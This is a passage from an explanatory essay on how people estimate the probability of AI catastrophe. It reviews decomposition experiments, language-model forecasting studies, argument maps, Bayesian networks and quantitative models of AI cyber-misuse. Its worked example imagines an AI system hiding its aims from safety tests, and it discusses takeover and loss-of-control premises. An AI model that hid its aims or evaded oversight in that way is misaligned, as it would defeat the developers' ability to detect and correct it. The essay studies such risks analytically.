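| Bank failures in a year | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area in square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
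| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's pants made per year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |

With splitting, the median error fell from a factor of about 27 to about 8 for the six large quantities, but rose from about 3 to about 10 for the four small ones. Splitting did worst on the question about Argentine immigrants because people were as unsure about each part as about the total, and they erred in the same direction on the parts. Two parts that are each 20% too high give a product that is 44% too high. MacGregor's later review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, likewise recommends splitting mainly for highly uncertain quantities and warns that multiplication is especially sensitive to correlated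 errors.

The probability of an AI catastrophe is uncertain, but nobody knows whether it is extreme. If it is one in five million, as Thorstad's stages imply, people can't guess it directly, and splitting the estimate into parts should help. If it is 20%, it is not extreme, and MacGregor and Armstrong's results give no reason to expect an improvement. MacGregor and Armstrong also say that the parts should be easier to estimate than the whole. Carlsmith's timelines premise may be easier, but people disagree so widely about disempowerment that this part looks no easier than the total.

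### Splitting probabilities

There is less evidence about splitting probability forecasts into parts than about splitting estimates of quantities. *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak*, a forum review, quotes a research survey that found only a few studies comparing split forecasts with those of a control group that judged the whole. Those the survey lists involved extending a series of past figures. For example, people predicted better when they estimated the trend and the seasonal pattern separately and then added them.

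The most favorable experiments on probabilities are by Don Kleinmuntz, Michael Fennema and Mark Peecher. In *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996), graduate business students judged 32 general knowledge questions. In one condition they gave a probability directly. In the other, they considered a related event and gave the probability of the answer if that event was true and if it was false. The researchers combined the figures with the rule

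P(A) = P(B) × P(A given B) + P(not B) × P(A given not B)

The combined probabilities were more accurate, and they were more consistent when the students answered the same questions again. Kleinmuntz and colleagues say the improvement occurs because combining people's answers cancels some of the random error in them.

*Divide and conquer?* (1993), by Max Henrion, Gregory Fischer and Theresa Mullin, reported less encouraging results. Participants estimated quantities from an almanac, giving ranges (five points on a probability distribution) instead of single figures. They did this either directly or by giving distributions for the quantity's components. Some used components the researchers had chosen, and others chose their own. Neither kind of splitting clearly improved accuracy or how often the true value fell inside people's ranges.

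*Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (Gomez, Rios and colleagues, 2024) studied a problem closer to AI risk, predicting what someone with their own goals will do. In April 2019, 96 people in Spain forecast whether Theresa May would call an election within 30 days, whether Coca-Cola's chief executive would announce a marijuana drink, and whether Rafael Nadal would play in a hard-court tournament. After a direct forecast, each participant estimated how likely success would have to be for the person to act, and how likely success really was.

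Suppose a participant thought that May would need a 60% chance of winning to call an election and that she had a 40% chance. One rule gives a 100% probability of an election if her chance is high enough and 0% if it isn't, so here it gives 0%. Another divides 40 by 40 + 60 and gives 40%. A third uses exponentials and gives 45%, and a fourth allows for how little the participant knows about the subject. The all-or-nothing rule did worse than the direct forecasts, and the other three did better on the Brier score.

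This result supports splitting less than it appears to. None of the three events happened, so any forecast above 50% favored the wrong outcome. About 41% of the direct forecasts were above 50%, compared with 47% of the recombined ones. The recombined forecasts therefore favored the right outcome slightly less often, but scored better because they were less extreme. The rule with exponentials always gives a probability between 27% and 73%, whatever a participant believes. As Gomez and colleagues report, recombining helped the worst forecasters and hurt the best, and about half the recombined forecasts scored worse than a constant guess of 50%.

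Thinking about the parts did seem to help some people. When participants could revise their direct forecasts at the end, 69% did not change them. Those who revised theirs improved their Brier scores by an average of 0.05. Someone who works through Carlsmith's premises and then gives an overall figure, as some of his reviewers did, may therefore give a more accurate one, even if they ignore the product of the premise probabilities.

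### How errors in the parts combine

Kleinmuntz's rule takes a weighted average of two judgments, which tends to reduce random errors. Its success is weak evidence for chains, because a chain multiplies its judgments and so accumulates their errors.

H. V. Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and James Dyer worked out the theory in *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* (1988), which expresses the random error in a split estimate in terms of the errors in its components. The school wing gives a simple case. Say the chance of opening on time is 80% after a dry summer and 40% after a wet one, and that each kind of summer has a 50% chance. The combined estimate is 60%. If the principal's three figures have independent random errors of typical size e, the error variance of the result is approximately

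(0.5² + 0.5² + (0.8 − 0.4)²) × e² = 0.66e²

If e is 10 percentage points, the combined estimate is typically off by about 8 points, compared with 10 for a direct guess of the same quality. But if the two conditional figures are 95% and 5%, the typical error rises to over 11 points, because a mistake about the weather shifts the combined estimate much more. Splitting still helps then if knowing the weather lets the principal judge the rest more precisely.

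Sigrún Andradóttir and Vicki Bier studied how many such events to use in *Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting* (1997). The best number depends on how informative the events are and how precisely people can estimate what follows from each. If the principal could divide the summer into n equally likely kinds and judge each one independently, the typical error would fall from 10 points to 10/√n, which is 5 points for four kinds and 2.5 for sixteen. But one person's judgments of sixteen kinds of summer would not be independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the typical error cannot fall below about 7 points, and four kinds already bring it to 7.9, so most of the benefit comes from the first few events.

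For a chain, it is easier to think in factors. Suppose each of six stages is typically off by a factor of 1.5, and call the correlation between the errors (on a log scale) ρ. The typical error of the product is then

1.5 raised to the power √(6 × (1 + 5ρ))

which is a factor of 2.7 if the errors are independent, 6.4 if ρ is 0.5, and 11 if they all move together. If a direct guess would be off by a factor of 10, the chain is much better in the first case and slightly worse in the last. An optimist who is too optimistic about every stage is in the last case.

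So a forecaster who wants the gains Kleinmuntz found might do better by averaging over a few rival views of AI, such as the pessimists' and the optimists', than by adding more stages.

### What people leave off the list

The experiments described so far take the split into parts as given, but others have tested whether people notice that a list is incomplete. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches, for a car that won't start. The full tree had six named branches, such as a weak battery and a faulty ignition, and a seventh for all other problems. People attributed 7.8% of failures to the seventh branch.

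Another group saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. The first group had given those three causes a total of 39%, so the figure for "all other problems" should have risen to about 47%, but it rose to only 14%. A third group saw a tree without the other three named branches and gave "all other problems" 23%, when the right figure was 61%. Experienced mechanics also missed most of what had been removed.

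These people recovered between a sixth and a third of the missing probability. Carlsmith said he would add a percentage point or two for routes to catastrophe that don't require all of his premises. If he had noticed only a sixth of what was missing, the correct addition would be 6 to 12 points, which is more than his original 5%. The fraction from the car experiment may not apply to AI, but the experiment is a good reason to distrust a small allowance for "other". It is also a reason to distrust a short list of ways people might prevent a catastrophe, since leaving some out would make survival look too unlikely.

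Fischhoff and his colleagues also found that people thought a branch more important when it appeared as two separate branches. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler made this the basis of support theory in 1994. According to the theory, people judge the probability of A, as opposed to B, as

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s is the support for each description, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. Support belongs to the description and not to the event itself, so two descriptions of one event can get different probabilities. Listing the components of A usually brings more evidence to mind and raises its support.

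In one experiment, people put the chance that a randomly chosen death was from natural causes at 58%. Others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their estimates added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the overall estimate was 32%, while the separate estimates for accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes added up to 53%. Later experimenters found that the effect can reverse when only unusual examples of a category are named, such as rare diseases, because people can then judge the whole category less likely. A list of far-fetched ways for AI to cause a disaster might therefore make readers think a disaster is less likely.

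Yudkowsky alleged that dividing an event into stages makes it look too unlikely. Support theory describes the opposite effect when an event is divided into alternative ways it could happen. Someone who lists routes to catastrophe will tend to overestimate its total probability, and someone who lists ways of stopping it will tend to overestimate the chance of survival. A chain lists requirements, which prompts readers to think of ways each one could fail. Support theory therefore indirectly predicts that a detailed chain will give a low probability.

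The number of listed outcomes can also bias a forecast. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen's *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005) describes a bias toward the "ignorance prior", which gives every listed outcome the same probability. Each stage of a chain has two outcomes, so this bias pulls its probability toward 50%. This may partly explain the moderate probabilities Yudkowsky complained about, including Silver's six estimates of 50%.

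A chain of multiplied probabilities that comes out below someone's holistic estimate is not necessarily too low. In 1973 Maya Bar-Hillel showed with simple gambles that people overestimate the chance that several events will all happen and underestimate the chance that at least one will. If people make the same mistake about AI, their holistic estimates of a catastrophe that requires several events are too high, and multiplying the probabilities corrects them. These experiments show that estimates depend on what gets divided and listed, but they cannot show which estimate of AI risk is closer to the truth.

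### Tests with AI forecasters

Language models can now forecast hundreds of questions under controlled conditions, which makes it much easier to compare methods. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) tested splitting questions into parts, using 500 questions about events in late 2025, such as court cases, economic figures and government decisions. One model searched the web for evidence and another, Gemini 3 Pro, gave the probability. In the split version, a model also wrote three to five sub-questions for each question, researched them and forecast their answers. Gemini 3 Pro then received all of this before giving its overall probability.

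The average Brier score was 0.141 for the direct forecasts and 0.132 for the forecasts that split each question into parts, where lower is better. When Bosse and colleagues resampled the questions, the split version scored better in 94.4% of samples, so the gain could still be luck. The split version also included extra research, done two days later, when more news was available. A fair comparison would have given the direct forecaster the same additional time and searches.

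The score's components show where the gain came from. The split forecasts matched the actual frequencies better, with a calibration error of 0.008 instead of 0.026, but were slightly worse at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not. The models' forecasts had been too high, averaging around 40% when 29% of the events happened, so the sub-questions may have helped mostly by correcting this bias.

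Gemini 3 Pro used the sub-questions as extra evidence for a holistic judgment, without multiplying any probabilities. This is closer to how Gomez's participants revised their forecasts than to Carlsmith's method.

Whether sub-questions help also depends on choosing the ones that matter. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict which factual questions their own forecasts would disagree about. They then had the models make many forecasts of the same event and compared pairs of forecasts to find the questions that actually divided them. The main test used 59 college basketball games with nine forecasts each. The model that predicted the disagreements had read every scouting report that the forecasts would use.

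For one game, the model predicted that its forecasts would disagree about whether free throws would be decisive. One actual disagreement was about whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. Reber and colleagues grouped similar questions and counted the groups that contained both predicted and actual disagreements. Only 13.4% did, compared with 39.2% when the researchers shuffled the two labels at random. On 15 questions about world events, the figures were 39.9% and 70.9%.

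A result below chance means that the questions the models raised were consistently different from the ones that later divided their answers. Asking for more specific questions narrowed the gap by about a third. Extracting the key questions from a single finished forecast left a much smaller gap, at 18.8% against 25.1% for a shuffle.

The models were mostly small, and Reber and colleagues counted every disagreement equally, regardless of how much it would have changed the forecast. They also didn't test whether knowing the real disagreements makes a forecast more accurate. But anyone who has a model write the stages of a chain should be wary of its first list. It would be better to collect several complete forecasts, find where they differ, and build the stages around those points. The table of Carlsmith's reviewers allows something similar for people, since it shows which premises the reviewers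 disagree on, but it covers only the six premises Carlsmith chose.

### A ten-step estimate from 2023

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, applied the chain method to the speed of AI progress. They wrote the essay for a contest in which the judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 between about 10% and 45%. The contest's definition was demanding. AI would have to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, which the two authors took to mean $25 an hour, including robots where a job needs them. They listed ten steps and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had come true:

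0.60 × 0.40 × 0.16 × 0.60 × 0.46 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.004

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledged that multiplying ten probabilities is almost bound to give a low answer, but they responded to both main objections. They said they hadn't missed routes because their steps were general enough to cover almost any kind of AI that runs on ordinary chips. They also said they had conditioned their estimates, and pointed to figures they had changed because they thought a world close to AGI would build chip factories much faster than ours, but would also be more likely to regulate AI or go to war over it.

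Sixteen years remain, so nobody can score the total. The steps look quite different now, however.

| Step | 2023 estimate | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | Far closer, with gold-medal results in olympiad mathematics in 2025 |
| AI learns tasks faster than people do | 40% | Largely true of mathematics and coding, open for manual and on-the-job skills |
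| Running cost below $25 an hour | 16% | True of many desk tasks, open for nearly all work |
| Cheap, capable robots | 60% | Not yet |
| Enough chips and electricity | 46% | Construction is rapid, but the amount needed is unknown |
| No derailment by regulation, AI-caused delay, war, pandemic or depression | 38% for all five together | None so far |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders based their doubts about algorithms partly on driving and radiology. They listed some thirty predictions of self-driving cars, most of which had already failed, and said it was not obvious that AI drivers would match people in cost and quality by 2043. A footnote to their essay allowed for commercial success this decade, and Waymo's driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities. The essay's point about radiology has held up better. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training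 radiologists because AI would outdo them within five or ten years, but hospitals still employ radiologists.

The cost step has changed the most. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that the human brain does 10²⁰ to 10²¹ calculations a second, and that matching it would have cost at least $250,000 an hour on 2023 chips. Because AI might need more or less computation than a brain, they spread their probability evenly over ten possibilities, from a hundred-thousandth of a brain's computation or less to a hundred thousand times as much or more. The cheapest possibility, to which they gave a 10% chance, contributed nearly two thirds of their 16% estimate.

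Today's models do a great deal of skilled desk work on hardware that many users share, often for less than $25 an hour. They don't yet do nearly all jobs, so the cost step has not come true, but they make the cheapest possibility much more plausible. Raising its probability from 10% to 50% and shrinking the others equally increases the probability of the cost step from 16% to 52%, and the whole estimate from 0.4% to 1.3%.

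The five derailment steps could suffer from the effect Tversky and Koehler described. Regulation, AI-caused delay, war, pandemics and depression each have a modest chance of stopping progress, but their combined chance is 62%. Someone asked the single question "Will some event outside the technology prevent this by 2043?" might well give a lower figure. The absence of a derailment so far is weak evidence by itself. If the 62% risk is spread evenly from mid-2023 to 2043, reaching late 2026 safely raises the chance of avoiding a derailment from 38% to 45%.

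### When an early stage comes true

If the first two steps were certain and everything else stayed the same, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate would be 1.7%. If the cost step were certain too, the estimate would be 10%, which they had said would be difficult to exceed with reasonable numbers.

The later steps should usually change too. The two authors were nearly certain that if AGI became cheap enough by 2043, it would be because it needed far less computing power than a brain. The world would then also need fewer chips and power plants. AI that could do most intellectual work would probably help design robots as well. If the robot and chip steps each rose to 80%, the 10% would become 24%. The authors had already allowed for some of this help, so a reader who raises the later figures risks counting it twice.

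An early success can also make a later step less likely. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected cheap, intelligent machines to frighten governments and rival countries, and their figures for regulation and war already reflect this. If the machines arrive sooner than expected, governments have less time to respond before 2043, but the shock may be greater. It is unclear which effect is stronger.

Fast AI progress is evidence mostly about the early stages of a chain that ends in catastrophe. A forecaster who didn't expect it should raise their probability that AI will arrive soon and ask why they were wrong. If they underestimated AI's abilities in general, they may also have underestimated how well it could evade human control. If they only underestimated how much money companies would spend, their estimates for the later stages need not change much.

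### The tournament's first results

The largest scored set of AI forecasts from people who also estimated existential risk comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which Sanders took part. It brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear war and pandemics. They answered 172 questions, 38 of which have resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports these probabilities for what actually happened on four AI questions:

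| Result that occurred | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. If the four results were independent, they would favor the experts' view by about 65 to 1, the product of the four ratios. But one cause, faster progress than either group expected, could explain all four. If the four results together carry no more information than a single question, they favor the experts by less than 3 to 1.

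Although the superforecasters did poorly on AI, they were about as accurate as the experts over all the tournament's short-run questions. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a rule that assumed no change or one that continued the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation.

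The tournament's organizers had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose views on existential risk to trust, but the correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-run risks were all close to zero. This is understandable, because a question about a mathematics test concerns only how fast AI improves. The superforecasters who judged Carlsmith's premises for Good Judgment already gave the timelines premise a probability of 80%. Their low overall estimate came mostly from the 5% they gave the disempowerment premise, which none of the resolved questions tested.

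The next group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. On one of them, the superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and the experts 9%, that Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Nobody can yet score the forecasts of catastrophe itself. If humanity reaches 2100 without a catastrophe, the evidence will favor a 1% forecast over a 10% forecast by only 0.99 to 0.90, or 1.1 to 1.

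## Argument maps and causal networks

Even without scored forecasts, people can write down how their reasons fit together so that others can find where they disagree. A tally records only the sign of each item, and a chained estimate follows a single path. Argument maps and causal models can show far more of the reasoning. They are easy to confuse because both consist of boxes joined by arrows, but the arrows mean different things.

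### Reasons and causes

An arrow in an argument map means that one claim is a reason to believe or doubt another, while an arrow in a causal model means that one event helps cause another.

Suppose a developer tests a new AI system for signs that it is hiding its aims, and the tests set off an alarm. In an argument map, an arrow runs from "the tests set off an alarm" to "the system is hiding its aims", and another runs from there to "the system will take over". In a causal model, the first arrow is reversed, because the hidden aims set off the alarm. The causal model also has an arrow from the alarm to the takeover. This arrow represents a protective effect, since developers who see an alarm can retrain the system or withdraw it.

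Some invented numbers show why this matters. Say that 20% of new systems hide their aims, and that the tests set off an alarm for 60% of those and 5% of the others. A system with hidden aims has a 10% chance of taking over if there is no alarm and a 4% chance if there is one. A system without hidden aims never takes over. The chance of a takeover is then

0.2 × 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.0128

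or about 1.3%. An alarm raises the chance of hidden aims from 20% to 75%, and the chance of a takeover to 3%, so it is a good reason to worry. But if the developer had never run the tests, the chance of a takeover would have been 0.2 × 0.10, or 2%. The alarm is evidence of danger, and it also makes the danger smaller.

Cancelling the tests would raise the chance of a takeover to 2%. Someone who read the argument map as a causal model, and concluded that alarms cause hidden aims, would expect cancelling the tests to cut the chance to 0.095 × 0.10, or about 1%, because only 9.5% of systems that pass the tests have hidden aims.

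Few people would confuse what a test shows with what it causes, but this mistake is easier to make with a long list of considerations. AI Impacts lists experts' concern as an argument that AI is dangerous, and the concern may be evidence of danger. But it can also lead to safety research and regulation, which lower the risk. Someone who gives the item a plus or a minus has to know whether they are scoring the evidence or the effect.

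### What argument mapping improves

Most research on argument maps comes from university courses in critical thinking, where students diagram each claim in a text with the reasons for and against it. In *Argument maps improve critical thinking*, Twardy (2004) describes how he and his colleagues at Monash University doubted the gains that the University of Melbourne claimed for its mapping course, and accepted a challenge to compare their students' progress on a standard test. He concluded that mapping more than tripled the gains from other methods.

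He thought the maps helped because they showed exactly where students went wrong. Students often mistook premises that work only in combination for separate reasons. Anyone who tallies arguments can make the same error. "AI systems will have goals of their own" and "goals of their own lead systems to seek power" support a conclusion about power-seeking only together, so they should count as one point in total.

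*Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) describes a 12-week seminar in which undergraduates mapped excerpts from philosophy papers and received individual feedback every week. Its students improved substantially more than other students on logical reasoning questions from the law school admission test. But the researchers did not assign students to the seminar at random, so it may have attracted more motivated students, and the weekly feedback may have helped as much as the maps.

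According to Korb, Nyberg and colleagues (2020), in *Individuals vs. BARD*, a meta-analysis by Alvarez Ortiz found that a one-semester course with argument mapping raised critical thinking scores by, at best, about 0.6 standard deviations more than other courses did. That would move an average student to about the 73rd percentile, which is a large gain for one semester.

The gains seem to depend on practice. Tim van Gelder, who helped devise the Melbourne method, complained in *How do you help your students to achieve really worthwhile gains* (2006) that outside researchers kept testing it without the many hours of practice and then failed to reproduce its results. If he is right, drawing a single map of the debate about AI is unlikely to improve someone's reasoning much.

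None of these studies measured forecasts. The tests mostly measure whether people can tell if a conclusion follows from stated premises, and a person can do that very well and still judge poorly which premises are true. No published study appears to show that argument mapping makes forecasts more accurate. A map could help with the known problem of double counting, because it shows when several arguments depend on the same premise. But nobody seems to have tested whether people who see the shared premise then adjust their probabilities by the right amount.

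### How a Bayesian network reaches an answer

A Bayesian network adds numbers to the diagram. The computer scientist Judea Pearl set out the method in a 1988 book. Every node has a table that gives its probability for each combination of its parents, which are the nodes with arrows leading into it. The arrows may not form a loop. To find the probability of one complete state of affairs, the software takes the matching entry from each table and multiplies them:

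P(all the nodes) = P(node 1 given its parents) × P(node 2 given its parents) × …

The probability of a claim given some evidence is the total probability of the states in which both are true, divided by the total probability of the states in which the evidence is true.

*BARD* (Nicholson, Korb and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Sam, a swimmer who fails a drug test. About 1% of swimmers cheat. The test detects 95% of cheats and falsely flags 2% of clean swimmers. Out of 10,000 swimmers, 95 of the 100 cheats and 198 of the 9,900 clean ones would test positive, so a positive result raises the chance that Sam cheated from 1% to 32%. A second positive result raises it to 96%, because about 90 of the cheats but only four of the clean swimmers would test positive twice.

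Then Sam's doctor confirms that Sam takes a rare medicine that can trigger a positive result, and the probability falls to 49%. This implies that about 10% of clean athletes on the medicine test positive, so two positive results are no longer very surprising in an innocent athlete who takes it. When learning of one cause makes another less likely, the pattern is called "explaining away".

Before the tests, learning that Sam took the medicine would not have changed the probability that she cheated. After two positive results, the same fact halves that probability. A tally cannot reproduce both effects, because it has to give the medicine the same score in both cases.

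This flexibility requires someone to supply many probabilities. A node with n yes-or-no parents needs 2ⁿ of them, one for each combination of the parents' states, so three parents require eight probabilities and ten require 1,024. If a forecaster drew arrows from each of AI Impacts' ten arguments to a single box marked "catastrophe", they would have to estimate the chance of catastrophe for every combination of right and wrong arguments, such as the first, fourth and seventh being right and the others wrong.

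The simpler methods avoid most of this work by making assumptions. Besides the starting odds, adding log-odds for ten arguments takes ten factors, and a tally takes one. Six yes-or-no events have 64 possible combinations, so a complete description of them could take 63 separate probabilities. Carlsmith's six premises need only six because a chain assumes that the outcome is impossible once any stage fails.

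A network lets a forecaster assign risk to cases where the chain assumes there is none, if that assumption seems wrong. Carlsmith gives a 13% chance that people could build advanced AI but would lack strong incentives to do so. His chain includes no risk from that case. If the risk in that case were 5%, the total would rise from 5.1% to 5.8%. Kokotajlo, whose overall estimate was well above the product of his stages, could have used a network to show where the rest of his risk came from.

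### Teams that build networks

BARD is software that guides a group through building a Bayesian network. Each member first builds a network alone, then sees the others' anonymous work and revises. This is a version of the Delphi method, which aims to get the benefits of discussion without letting the most confident or senior person dominate. The US intelligence community's research agency paid for BARD as part of a program to improve analysts' reasoning.

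Korb and colleagues tested BARD on three problems over five weeks. They randomly assigned 256 people either to teams that used it or to work alone with ordinary office software and some training in calculating probabilities by hand. Markers gave points for correct answers and for mentioning the right reasons.

| Problem | BARD teams, average points | Individuals, average points | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
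| Smoking and cancer | 7.4 | 3.5 | 13 |
| Kernel error, part 1 | 8.4 | 4.1 | 18 |
| Kernel error, part 2 | 9.8 | 2.8 | 16 |
| Cyberattack, part 1 | 5.0 | 2.2 | 22 |
| Cyberattack, part 2 | 5.4 | 3.0 | 16 |

The teams outscored the individuals every time, by 1.4 to 2.2 standard deviations of the individuals' scores on each problem. Their lead grew in Part 2 of the kernel error problem, which required explaining away, but not in Part 2 of the cyberattack problem, which involved pieces of evidence that depended on one another, as arguments about AI often do. With only one problem of each kind, this difference may mean little.

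The comparison favored BARD because it set groups of about five active members against single people, and because the software prompted teams to include points that people often leave out of their reports. Nearly half the participants dropped out before the end, and the researchers had built the system they were testing. The agency had planned a larger independent trial, but so many volunteers left that it ended without useful data.

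*Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving* (Cruz et al., 2020) had individuals use the software, which removed the advantage of working in a group. Those with BARD earned 48% of the points, compared with 32% for a control group, a difference of 0.8 standard deviations. Building a network therefore seems to help even without a team. The effect in the team experiment was about twice as large, mainly because the people working alone in that experiment scored only 17%. The teams scored 41%, less than the individuals with BARD in the earlier experiment, which took place in a laboratory and had participants compete for bonuses.

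A more basic limitation is that the problems supplied all the probabilities, so participants only had to arrange them correctly and calculate the result. Korb and his colleagues compare a network to a calculator, which prevents arithmetical errors but cannot correct the numbers people enter. For AI catastrophe, people disagree about those numbers by factors of hundreds. The experiments suggest that a network would help people take the starting odds into account, which most British analysts who used Analysis of Competing Hypotheses failed to do, but they don't show that it would improve anyone's estimate of a stage's probability.

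### From a map of disagreements to numbers

In 2019, Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah published a diagram of the main disagreements about AI risk. In 2021, the Modeling Transformative AI Risks project set out to extend the diagram and eventually turn it into a quantitative model. Its summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), begins with analogies and general beliefs about intelligence. It then covers the technologies that could lead to human-level AI, how quickly such systems might improve, whether training could give them goals of their own, what safety research might achieve, and how people might lose control of AI.

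The project's members said an arrow in their map means that information about one box changes the probability of another, whether or not one causes the other. Arrows of this kind are enough to calculate a probability from evidence. But the members also hoped to use the finished model to compare safety strategies, which requires the arrows along which a strategy has its effects to be causal.

The software version covers much less than the map. *A Model Based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, a 2023 guide from the project, describes a program in which users can set probabilities for Carlsmith's premises with six sliders or load his reviewers' estimates. The program also includes what forecasters call an outside view, an estimate based on how similar cases have turned out instead of on the details of this one. It lists five considerations for this estimate, including what happens when a more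 capable species arrives, how past predictions of human extinction have fared, and how well people have predicted new technologies.

Users choose how much weight to give the chain and the outside view. Suppose the chain gives 5% and a skeptical user sets the outside view at 1%. The weighted average is 4% if the chain counts three times as much, and 3% if the two count equally. If another user finds the comparison with a new species convincing and sets the outside view at 30%, the same weights give 11% and 17.5%. The outside view can therefore affect the answer more than any of the six premises, but the program has no method for estimating it. Dashed arrows connect the five considerations to the rest of the diagram, but according to the guide, the calculation does not use them. This half of the program is still an argument map, and the user has to read it and make a holistic judgment.

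The guide rejects a simple count of arguments because the arguments almost always share assumptions. They were difficult to combine into one model because they often start from incompatible pictures of what will happen.

Researchers who discussed the model at a workshop found a similar problem inside Carlsmith's chain. His premise that alignment is difficult can be true even if some developers succeed and use their well-behaved systems to defend against the others. Anyone estimating the later premises therefore has to imagine worlds with and without such defenders and average over both cases. Some participants suggested splitting the premise into how likely people are to build dangerous systems and how hard it is to build safe ones. A network could then have separate arrows from each part to the later stages.

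The guide's best evidence for modeling comes from a dispute about old oil platforms off Santa Barbara. Environmental groups, oil companies, fishermen and government agencies had disagreed for decades about how to decommission them. After modelers built an explicit model of the options and their effects, 20 of 22 organizations agreed on one plan, which California then wrote into law. As with the Denver bullets, agreement does not show that the predictions were right. The parties also chose among known options, whereas people who disagree about AI risk often disagree about what could happen.

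Building these models by hand is slow. Meyer's master's thesis, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2025), uses language models to build them. His system, AMTAIR, turns a text into a structured outline of its claims, then adds probabilities and converts the outline into a Bayesian network. Meyer used it to extract Carlsmith's argument and says it reduced weeks of work to minutes.

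Carlsmith's report is an easy case for extraction. The thesis chapter *Context and Theoretical Foundations* points out that it already has numbered premises, clear dependencies and a probability for each premise. Most writing about AI risk has none of these, so a language model would have to supply probabilities that the author never gave. It would also have to decide whether each "because" introduces a cause or a reason, and a mistake would reverse an arrow. Meyer describes the extraction as imperfect and its validation as preliminary. His system may be most useful for comparing several writers quickly, if each writer then checks the network extracted from their work.

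### Models of AI misuse

Engineers have long used causal models to estimate the risk of accidents in nuclear power stations and aircraft. SaferAI, a nonprofit, has adapted their methods to AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this approach with safety cases, the structured arguments that some AI companies use to show that a system is safe. A safety case is close to an argument map. The SaferAI models instead follow "a chronological or causal logic", from something an AI system can do to the harm that results.

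The main application so far is cybercrime. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models, each for a different kind of attack, and calculated the expected damage in each as

attackers × attempts per attacker each year × chance of success × damage per success

Small increases compound in this formula, so if AI raised each of the four factors by 20%, the expected damage would rise by 107%.

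The chance of success is itself a chained estimate, with a stage for each step of the attack. Where an attacker could complete a step in either of two ways, the model combined their probabilities as P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B), which assumes that the two are independent.

The probability of every step also depends on how well AI systems perform on standard tests of cybersecurity skills. If AI turns out to be better than expected, the modelers raise the test score once, and the probabilities of all the steps change together. This accounts for one cause that affects every step, but not for others, such as an attacker who is better than usual at everything.

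The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts to provide the numbers, and nine took part. A single model required up to 50 estimates from each expert, each with a range and a reason. The experts then discussed their answers and made the estimates again. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, varied much more than their estimates of probabilities. One expert's figure for attackers with AI was only a third of the figure for attackers without it, perhaps because the expert had overlooked the starting value.

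The researchers used a language model, playing five different experts, to fill in the remaining models. On the one model that people had also estimated, its probabilities were within 6% of theirs on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The people's estimates of how much AI increased the total risk were sometimes more than ten times as high as the language model's, and nobody knows which were closer to the truth.

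The AI systems available in late 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine models and reduced it in the other two. The reductions arose partly because the language model predicted that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, and partly because it often gave ranges that were too narrow, which can lower the average. Suppose an attack usually causes $1 million of damage but has a 10% chance of causing $41 million, so the average is $5 million. An estimator who still thinks $1 million is most likely, but gives a range of only $1 million to $3 million, cuts the average by more than half without having any reason to think attacks have become less harmful.

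Murray and his colleagues warn against using their exact figures to make decisions. Like Carlsmith, they published the figures so that experts could say which ones they disagreed with.

The methodology is also meant for the risk of losing control of AI, but that risk lacks the baseline the method starts from. For cybercrime, the modelers use past cases to estimate the damage that attackers do without AI, then estimate how much AI adds. There is no similar history of takeovers without AI, so a model of AI takeover would have to estimate every factor without a baseline, as Carlsmith did.

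### When the structure changes the answer

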